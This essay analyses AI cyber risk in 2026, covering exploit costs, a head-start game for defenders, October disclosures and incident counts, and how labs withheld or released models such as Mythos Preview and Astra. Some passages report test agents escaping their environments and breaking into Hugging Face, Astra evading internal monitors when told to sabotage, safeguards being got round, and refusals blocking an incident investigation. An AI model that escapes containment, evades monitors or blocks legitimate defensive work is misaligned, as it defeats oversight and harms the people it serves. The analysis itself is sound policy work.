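total cost = generating reports + validating them + proving impact + preparing fixes + reviewing and shipping them

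A model directly cuts the cost of generating reports. The other costs have so far been mostly skilled labour. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical search that produces 100 reports, 20 of them genuine, with labour at $150 an hour.

| Stage | Work | Cost | Cost with 90 percent cheaper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating reports | Running the model | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Validating | 1 hour for each of 100 reports | $15,000 | $15,000 |
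| Proving impact | 4 hours for each of 20 flaws | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Preparing fixes | 8 hours per flaw | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Reviewing and shipping | 10 hours per flaw | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $91,000 | $82,000 |

The cost per fixed flaw falls about 10 percent, from $4,550 to $4,100. If defenders use the savings to run ten times as many searches, they receive 1,000 reports and need 1,000 hours just to find out which are real. An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw and doesn't have to write a fix that works on every customer's machine.

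A well-staffed organisation can cope with this. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, and 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. It already had systems for removing duplicate reports, testing fixes and releasing them. Volunteers maintain much of the world's other open-source software, and for them even a false report can use up an evening of unpaid work. Models can also do some of the validation and repair, so the labour in the table should shrink. But someone who understands the program usually still has to decide whether a fix will break something else.

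PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, shows what happens when few people are available to fix a flaw. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a 2024 security audit had already pointed to one of PHP's two most notorious flaws. Work on a fix stalled repeatedly because every proposed repair risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, the few developers who knew that part of the code had other duties, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. Making flaws easier to find would not have helped, since PHP's developers already knew about this one. The fix became urgent two years later, when AI produced an exploit.

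### What a head start is worth

If defenders need more time than attackers, a lab might help them by giving them its model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. The lab decides how many weeks defenders have its new model to themselves. It can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from both sides.

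An attacker and a defender then race over the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a fix. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it. Each side attempts one step per week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. For example, an attempt to build an exploit works 26 percent of the time with Mythos Preview, compared with 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6.

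Adding up the average waits for each step gives these times for a single flaw:

| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a fix after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

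Moving both sides from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview speeds up the fix by three weeks but the exploit by more than four and a half. If only the defender moves, the fix comes out before the exploit is ready. (The table leaves out the attacker's other route, which is to work backwards from the published fix.)

The full game leads to the same conclusion. As both sides progress together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, its measure of attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses barely change, from 13.79 to 13.22 in the game's units. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, losses drop to 9.47. Defenders gain much more from being ahead than from both sides becoming more capable. Withholding Mythos Preview from everyone doesn't help defenders much either, because it leaves both sides equal at the older level.

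For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice in the game is a 24-week head start. That number deserves much less trust than the general argument. It balances the defender's losses against a penalty for delaying the release, which Landolt and colleagues had to choose themselves. It falls to 12 weeks if the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two. The weekly success rates are estimates rather than measurements, made by five copies of GPT-5.1 that played security experts and read benchmark results. The game also assumes that the attacker cares only about damage and that the defender can see everything the attacker does.

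The most important assumption in practice is that attackers stay a generation behind until the lab lets them catch up. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners, so another company would have ended the 24-week head start early. Only those partners had Mythos Preview, whereas in the game the defender of every flaw has the lab's new model.

GovAI's respondents had similar doubts. The median respondent thought giving vetted defenders a model four months before an open-weight release would reduce the risk from worms, but several questioned whether four months was long enough. Some argued that the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit. Respondents also disagreed about how much keeping a model closed and adding safeguards would help, and they expected these measures to stop mainly less skilled attackers.

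In the game, the success rates for writing and testing fixes affect the outcome more than any of the attacker's abilities. A lab could therefore get more out of a short head start by paying people to review and test fixes. Faster installation would also help, because attackers in the game would gain nothing by reverse-engineering fixes if users installed them within about two weeks instead of nine.

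### The disclosures of October 2026

The first rough test of these ideas came in autumn 2026, during what security people call Black October. It began with announcements of flaws. On 21 October, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a web server remotely. GitLab, a service that companies use to store and manage source code, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

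Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, writes that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, independently discovered the PHP flaws with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The wave of disclosures is therefore evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find, but it provides little evidence about what criminals do with open-weight models.

A disclosure can do damage before anyone attacks. Word of the PHP flaws leaked before the fix was ready, and governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline to protect them. Some of that disruption may have been unnecessary. Silcock cites critics who consider PHP2Shell overblown because AI-written exploits often assume unrealistic conditions, such as a server that already runs code the attacker has uploaded.

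### Whether attacks increased

Some attackers did move fast. In September, attackers began exploiting an earlier GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the fix came out, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several other companies saw early attempts. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes the reports of early PHP2Shell exploitation.

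A genuine attempt to break in can create work for defenders whether or not it succeeds. After somebody tried to use the October GitLab flaw against Alpine Linux, a free operating system, its developers rebuilt their server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). They also found that updating GitLab alone had left the flaw open in Ruby, a programming language that GitLab uses.

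Counts of actual incidents are more useful. The firms in the Reuters survey gave these figures for October 2026:

| Firm | Change in incidents or attacks |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72 percent on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60 percent |
| Rapid7 | Up 41 percent, with severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27 percent |
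| Sophos and Huntress | Flat |

Most firms saw a clear increase, and many put it between 30 and 100 percent. These firms profit from alarm about hacking, but so do the two that reported no change. Requests for help probably exaggerate the rise more than incident counts do. Wiz received three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, but people suspect more breaches after a month of frightening news. A victim turned away by one firm will also call another, so several firms can count the same request.

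The increase also began before October. Hinton's article on Kroll cites the security company GuidePoint, which counted 2,760 victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in the third quarter. That was 75 percent more than a year earlier and 21 percent more than in the second quarter. By these figures, about 60 percent of the year's increase had happened by the second quarter, before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 can't have caused that part, though older models may have contributed.

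Attackers also did not necessarily need the newly cheap exploits. Henderson says Kroll has handled more than a dozen attacks carried out by AI agents, and that every one began with a program's account that had more rights than it needed. The attackers used unrestricted underground models, and Henderson considers the attacks very simple. They took the cheapest reliable way in, as *Demystifying the Mythos* would predict. AI seems to have saved them labour once they were inside, and Henderson believes it has made extortion possible for people working alone.

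The cost of a working exploit fell enormously in 2026, while incidents at most of these firms less than doubled. This fits the view that factors other than the cost of exploits limit attackers. But two months is a short time for criminals to build new operations around a model, so incidents may grow more later.

### From attacks to damage

The number of incidents is a poor measure of damage because a few incidents cause most of it. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims*, describes a study of 69,683 insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Half of the claims by large companies exceeded about $283,000, and the top 2.5 percent exceeded $22 million, about 78 times as much. If October's extra incidents were mostly minor, as Rapid7's figures suggest, total damage may have risen much less than the number of incidents. A single very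 large attack could instead make damage rise more than the number of incidents.

On October 29, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than seven times the ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced for all of 2025. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) warns against drawing strong conclusions from the theft, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being robbed. A theft this large would dominate any estimate of the month's losses, so an estimate of how much AI added to them depends heavily on whether AI made the theft possible.

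An attack on French supermarkets is easier to separate from the disclosures. On the night of 11 October, ten days before the PHP fixes, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in an estimated 350 to 700 stores and heated fridges to about 50°C. The head of one supermarket group put the cost at tens of millions of euros. Hinton (2026), in *Many Hacked Supermarket Fridges Had Reached End Of Life, Danfoss Says*, reports that many of the systems were too old to receive security updates. A faster search for new flaws would not have protected those systems.

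Broader loss figures can't yet settle the question. The insurance study ends a year before Black October. In August, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, estimated the country's annual losses from data theft, espionage and sabotage at between €211 billion and €270.8 billion (Hinton 2026, *German Cyber Attack Losses Now Come With A Range*). Bitkom gave a range because the share of companies certain they had suffered a successful attack fell from 87 to 67 percent in a year, while the share that only suspected one rose from 10 to 29 percent. The top of the range is 28 percent above the bottom, so even a 20 percent rise in actual losses could go undetected.

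### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been fine

A few weeks before the PHP disclosures, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He considered GLM-5.3 just as capable, and anyone had been able to download it for over a month by the time he wrote, with little public evidence of disaster. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

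On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" described a period when the whole software industry has to change how it works, at considerable expense. He also gave more credit to those who had soberly predicted an unstable period. He thought the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital services, but conceded that this could change.

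The incident data support the moderate version of his claim. Two months after GLM-5.3 came out, attacks had increased but public infrastructure was still working. But this is weak evidence about the worst cases. In GovAI's scenario, a hacker spends three months of full-time work building an elite exploit, so someone who started when GLM-5.3 came out would still have been working on it at the end of October. Changes in the risk of rare disasters also take a long time to detect. If the release had raised the yearly chance of a worm that does $10 billion in damage from 5 to 15 percent, the chance of seeing one within two months would still have been under 3 percent.

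The more serious problem is that by the time GLM-5.3 came out in August, Mozilla and other organisations had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws from the first day, before users had any of those fixes. In the terms of *The Oracle's Gambit*, both sides would have had Mythos Preview and defenders would have had no lead.

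Lambert is right that the release would have brought forward something that was coming anyway, by a little under five months. The harm from that would have depended mostly on how much the early fixes achieved. Researchers could estimate this by testing GLM-5.3 on the April and August versions of Firefox and other repaired programs, and counting how many more working exploits it builds against the April versions.

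## What lab policies measure and how labs decided in 2026

Anthropic and the other labs that held something back in 2026 mostly justified their decisions by what a model could do and whether its safeguards were good enough. None gave marginal risk as its reason, which for Mythos Preview would be the extra harm done by an open release in April. This is partly because most of their written policies define a dangerous ability without reference to what an attack costs.

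### The wording of the cyber thresholds

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum compared the cyber thresholds of six member companies, as they stood in January. The table shows whether each company judges a model's abilities on their own (absolute), only by comparison with what people can do without the model (relative), or partly each way (mixed).

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it | Wording | Cost, time or expertise |
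|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on fairly well-protected targets | Mixed | Not named |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Absolute | Not named |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Mixed | Not named |
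| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Relative | Not named |
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws, beyond what public tools allow | Relative | Expertise |
| Meta | Takes over a well-protected company network, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enables fraud that does widespread economic damage | Mostly absolute | Time |
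| Microsoft, High | Gives people of low to medium skill meaningful uplift with highly disruptive attacks | Relative | Expertise |

No company gives a figure in dollars or hours. Several use "significantly", "meaningful" or "material" instead, and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much uplift those words mean.

Google DeepMind comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because its threshold counts added harm. A "cost differential score" like the one Rodriguez and colleagues proposed at the same company would be a natural way to estimate that harm, but the threshold doesn't require one. Under Meta's wording on zero-days, whether a model crosses the threshold depends partly on how fast defenders patch, so the same model could cross it in a year of slow patching and stay below it a year later. Meta is also the only one of the six with a threshold for large-scale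 fraud, so it is the company most likely to have noticed Clerk, the office assistant that made extortion profitable.

The Forum's summary of the consensus is closer to a cost rule than most of the policies it summarises. It places the critical point where a model "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. It also recommends testing whether a model does tasks such as finding a zero-day or moving through a network significantly better than other available resources. The result depends on which resources the lab picks, and the Forum mentions a search engine as a possible comparison. A model can be far better than a search engine but no better than GLM-5.3.

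The Forum admits two gaps that matter for attackers' costs. Most frameworks focus on beginners and barely cover highly skilled groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The companies also have not settled how to weigh a small uplift for many novices against a large uplift for one attacker.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline and its clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares AI with older tools, but mainly to decide which kinds of ability to track. To qualify, an ability must create a risk that passes five tests. One test is that the harm is "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not achievable "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with non-frontier tools such as those available in 2021. A fall in cost can therefore be enough to pass this test.

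The framework covers only very large harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ransomware payments traced in 2025 came to $820 million. Even if a model made extortion ten times as common, payments alone would still be far below the framework's threshold.

OpenAI measures each model against thresholds for the kinds of ability it tracks. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human help. These thresholds specify the attacker's expertise but not money or time, and only High is defined relative to a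 baseline. The cyber thresholds have no baseline date.

A fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting, but it has the drawback described earlier, that a model can cross the threshold while adding nothing to what attackers already have. OpenAI deals with this in a separate clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it

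- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
- judges that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The last condition is easy to meet if the rival has published its weights, because almost any working classifier is better than safeguards that users can remove. Most of the protection then comes from OpenAI's own judgment of the overall risk. The clause seems to fit GLM-5.3, which can automate the exploitation of real flaws, but OpenAI gave no sign of relying on the clause in its September announcements about its model Astra.

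Both the net-new test and the clause still appear to be in force. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August, the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further, but in September it assessed Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biology and describes cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which is nearly a statement about cost. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, counting risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.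 The single-incident requirement excludes a lot of cheap crime. If a model led to 200,000 extortions that each did $10,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single extortion would come near the threshold.

### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy the month after the Forum's snapshot. The first version (2023) tied levels of ability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with external review, as well as an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

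According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports, due every three to six months, are meant to give a candid account of a model's absolute risk even when it adds little marginal risk because other labs' models are just as dangerous. Using both measures is sensible, because a lab that published only marginal risk could miss small increases adding up to a large one, while absolute risk alone wouldn't show what withholding the next model would achieve.

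### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

None of the labs publicly justified its main 2026 decisions with an estimate of how much a model would cut attackers' costs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April on the grounds that the model surpassed "all but the most skilled" people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The argument about costs came from Just Security, which argued that exploiting a new flaw normally takes experts a lot of time and resources, so the model could bring high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups.

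Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to 40 other organisations. It set aside $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. At $750 an attempt, as in the example at the start, the credits would pay for about 133,000 attempts. The programme later grew to 200 organisations, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

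Anthropic had said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Fable 5, a public model with such safeguards, was the first result. An attacker's costs with a model like this depend as much on the safeguards as on the model's skill. An attacker who doesn't know how to get around the safeguards gets nothing, as the Cybench test showed, but a reliable workaround bought for $500 adds only that amount to the usual price of using a model that is very capable at hacking.

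A federal decision barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic paused the rollout of both. The R Street Institute says the pause temporarily shut out every user, including American defenders.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai also delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, citing the model's hacking ability. It planned to spend the two-week delay testing and strengthening the model's controls while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, Axios reported. As evidence, Z.ai compared the model's benchmark scores with those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. To judge marginal risk, it should have compared GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 instead, because nobody could download the other two models.

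Two weeks is also shorter than the usual patch gap. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after the delay. The delay may have most helped those responsible for software in which flaws had already been found. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

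### Astra, from first warning to release

Astra was the clearest test of a capability threshold. On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). No earlier model had been rated above High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, which is easier under a capability threshold than under a marginal-cost rule.

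Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, thought OpenAI might be the first leading lab to slow down over its own model's abilities. She also noted that in the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times. In one case they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was therefore worried about what its models might do without any criminal involved, which a calculation of attackers' costs can't cover.

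The precautions delayed training and made some models more expensive to run. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. On this version, Astra ran its own code in the engine far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took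 full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The token count is the closest thing to cost evidence in any of these decisions. If a model needs a fifth of the tokens at the same price per token, the token cost of an exploit falls by 80 percent. But OpenAI gave no price per exploit, and it compared Astra only with its own previous model, while an attacker would want a comparison with GLM-5.3.

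Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra to the public. The model had reached the top level of the framework, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and withholding only the most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got access to those abilities, and vetted defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios noted that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

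We can use one of OpenAI's safeguard figures to roughly estimate how many tries an attacker needs. In tests with known tricks for getting around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request independently had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get an answer from Astra, compared with 2.4 for Sol. The real difference could be much larger, because OpenAI can close an account after a few suspicious requests, or much smaller, because an attacker can reuse a wording that works.

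It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August OpenAI was still planning the update, and some work on Astra continued under tighter controls. OpenAI says the safeguards it built reduced the risk enough. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it against the 2025 framework, which has no detailed Critical standard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage, which weakens one of the safeguards the release depended on.

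### GPT-6 Cyber, a six-week delay and secret mathematics

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a version of Astra that the company trained for security work and released in November. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse fewer tasks that could help either attackers or defenders. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI initially offered this model only to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for people who simulate attacks, because of what the model could do in the wrong hands.

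Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both used the same harness, so the improvement presumably came from the model. The counts don't show whether exploits became cheaper, because that also depends on what each test cost. If the GPT-6 Cyber test cost ten times as much, each exploit would be more expensive even though there were 5.7 times as many. Shao adds that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, and that an attacker would need ordinary access to the machine before using the exploits.

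On 30 November Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers meant to catch misuse did not yet meet the standard a more capable model requires (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, partly because the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking, and Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. Amodei's reason for the delay is based on how the safeguards compare with the model's abilities, so it would apply even if every criminal already had an equally capable model, although the delay would then protect very few people from misuse.

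Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and did not disclose the methods or name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not cite attacker costs, but those costs favour secrecy here. Discovery is probably most of the fixed cost of an attack that relies on a mathematical method, and publication would cut that cost to almost nothing for every capable attacker at once. However, the two labs made their discoveries separately, so a third may soon do the same.

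### Whether restriction buys more than a few months

The most common criticism of these decisions is that they only postpone the problem. Just Security made this point about Mythos Preview in the spring, and GLM-5.3 largely confirmed it before the end of August. The restriction itself may still have caused part of the delay. Chinese labs catch up partly by distillation, training a model on a better model's answers, and this is harder when only fifty organisations have access to the better model.

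OpenAI replies that a few months are worth having. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. This is a good argument for Glasswing, because Mozilla and others used the months to fix hundreds of flaws, but a poor one for Z.ai's two weeks.

The criticism is also wrong about the purpose of the Astra delay and of Anthropic's in November. Those labs were mainly building safeguards that would stay in place after the release, not waiting for defenders to patch their software, so a delay of four or six weeks could have a lasting effect. This works only if the lab keeps its weights private and attackers can't do as well with an open-weight model.

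### Who gets access

Restricting access also gives a few companies a lot of power. According to Just Security, organisations without access to the best models may move to services run by the few companies that have it. European governments asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. The US government reportedly resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations to Glasswing.

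In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and confining the strongest abilities to "a small number of selected organizations". Just Security wants governments to make more release decisions instead of companies, and American officials have already agreed to test more labs' models before release. But a government ban on foreign users of Fable and Mythos shut out more defenders than any lab had.

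The R Street Institute makes the strongest case for small defenders. Labs tend to choose large, well-known partners, so hospitals, utilities and local banks have to wait. In the institute's example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank should win because it can scan its own source code and fix what it finds. This is true of software the bank wrote itself, but the bank has to wait for suppliers to fix the software it buys.

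For the same reason, small organisations benefit from Glasswing without taking part in it. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital gets the fix too. But Glasswing doesn't help the hospital with old machines whose makers no longer issue updates, or with specialised software whose makers aren't partners.

The institute also argues that restriction is pointless because attackers already have comparable tools. It cites AISLE's finding that eight out of eight inexpensive models, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, detected one of the best-known flaws found by Mythos Preview, although AISLE had shown them the relevant code. This argument weakens the complaint about small defenders. If the 11-cent model is nearly as good as Mythos Preview, a hospital left out of Glasswing can use it and has lost little. If Mythos Preview is much better, the hospital has lost a lot, but a general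 release would also have helped attackers a lot. To answer this objection, the institute would have to show that defenders gain more than attackers from the same tool. Its bank example attempts to do so, but the results of *The Oracle's Gambit* suggest otherwise, since defenders gained little when both sides upgraded together.

Vetted access can also fail defenders in an emergency. Axios reported that after the break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked the work. A company in the middle of an incident needs an answer the same day, so it can't spend weeks looking for a way around a refusal, as an attacker can.

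### Commercial motives

Labs can profit from restricting access to their models. Shao describes GPT-6 Cyber as part of OpenAI's push to sell security tools to businesses. It was the company's fourth security model of the year, and OpenAI had recently hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises the version sold to approved customers. Most of the evidence about these models comes from the labs' own tests, as Bot Mutiny points out about GPT-6 Cyber.

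Amodei answers that Anthropic has accepted "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". Such delays are hard to explain as a sales tactic. A lab that holds back its best model for six weeks loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, and OpenAI's pause in training slowed its future products. Vetted access is more open to suspicion, because the lab sells the restricted product and decides who may buy it. A commercial motive is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, such as the price per exploit with and without the model, though it doesn't make the restriction wrong.

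Johnson reports that Amodei also suggested new legislation that could let a federal centre decide when a lab has to pause training. Such a rule would make it harder for labs to pause only when it suited them. It would also hold back Anthropic's American competitors while Anthropic is paused, but it would not apply to Z.ai.

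## Weighing attacker costs when choosing what to withhold

A lab that wants to use attackers' costs in its decisions needs a procedure it can finish in the few weeks before a release. The one described here is an illustration, and no lab has adopted it. It looks at one ability at a time, because a model can add almost nothing to what criminals already have in one respect and a great deal in another. For each ability, the lab asks:

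1. What share of the total cost of an attack does it remove?
2. How many attackers does that move past the point where an attack pays?
3. How soon will attackers be able to get an equivalent for free?
4. How severe is the worst plausible outcome?
5. What do defenders lose if the lab withholds it?

### Where the answers come from

A lab has to calculate the cost share over the whole attack, including delivery and extortion, and compare its model with the cheapest option attackers already have. Tests and market prices allow a rough estimate. The number of new attackers is much harder to estimate, because nobody counts the would-be attackers who gave up. A lab can still estimate the number of new targets. If each user of a program is worth $40 to an attacker, for example, cutting the price of an exploit from $40,000 to $1,000 makes every program with between 25 and 1,000 users worth attacking.

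How long it takes for a free equivalent of a closed model to appear depends on the capability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks as of 3 December. On simulated intrusions, the gap was about five months, based on AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a model whose weights came out in November with a closed one from June. For exploit writing, Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap was six to seven months.

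These estimates go out of date quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July the top American models averaged 76.2 percent on a test of exploit building, 44 points ahead of Kimi K3. About five weeks later, GLM-5.3 had roughly halved that gap, according to Z.ai's own tests.

A free model also doesn't reach everyone on the same day. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which rules out most small groups unless they rent. Commey's main point is that withholding delays only those who have no other way to get the ability, and that these may be defenders more often than attackers. The paper puts this in a formula:

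what a release adds for a group = usefulness × e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of years the lab looks ahead, 1/λ is the group's average wait for a substitute, and the exponential term is the chance that the group still lacks one after t years. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-resourced attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. After a year of withholding, 39 percent of those attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still lack the ability, so a release would add more for defenders.

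A release can also easily help attackers more than defenders. If attackers would otherwise wait half a year and defenders two years, but the ability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, a release adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. Casual attackers, who would barely look for a substitute, gain almost all of the ability's usefulness from a release. A lab should therefore answer the third question separately for spy agencies, criminal gangs and casual attackers such as bored teenagers.

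The break-in at Hugging Face, where safeguards on hosted models blocked the investigation, is a useful case for the fifth question. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after it switched to an open-weight model, AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions in hours instead of the usual days. A count of blocked requests would badly understate what defenders lose when they have to wait days in an emergency.

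### Four abilities compared

The table gives rough answers for four abilities as of late 2026. A full exploit chain is a set of exploits that together give an attacker control of a machine or its files. An unaided intrusion is a break-in that a model carries out from first foothold to final goal without human help.

| | Phishing text | Scanning for flaws | Full exploit chains | Unaided intrusion |
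|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cost removed | Very small | Small to moderate | Large if the exploit is the bottleneck | Large, mostly labour per target |
| New attackers | Few | Some, mostly skilled | Many | Many, including people working alone |
| Free equivalent | Already exists | Mostly exists | Exists at GLM-5.3's level; the best is months away | Exists at Mythos 5's level; the best is months away |
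| Worst outcome | More fraud | A secret flaw in software everyone uses | A worm | Break-ins at many vital services at once |
| Loss to defenders | Small | Very large | Moderate | Moderate |
| Decision | Release | Release, maintainers first | Vetted access | Vetted access |

The ability to write phishing text is clearly not worth withholding. Writing the text was probably never the main obstacle for attackers, who can rent a complete phishing kit for $350 a month, and a model that can't write a persuasive email would also be unable to write a good business letter.

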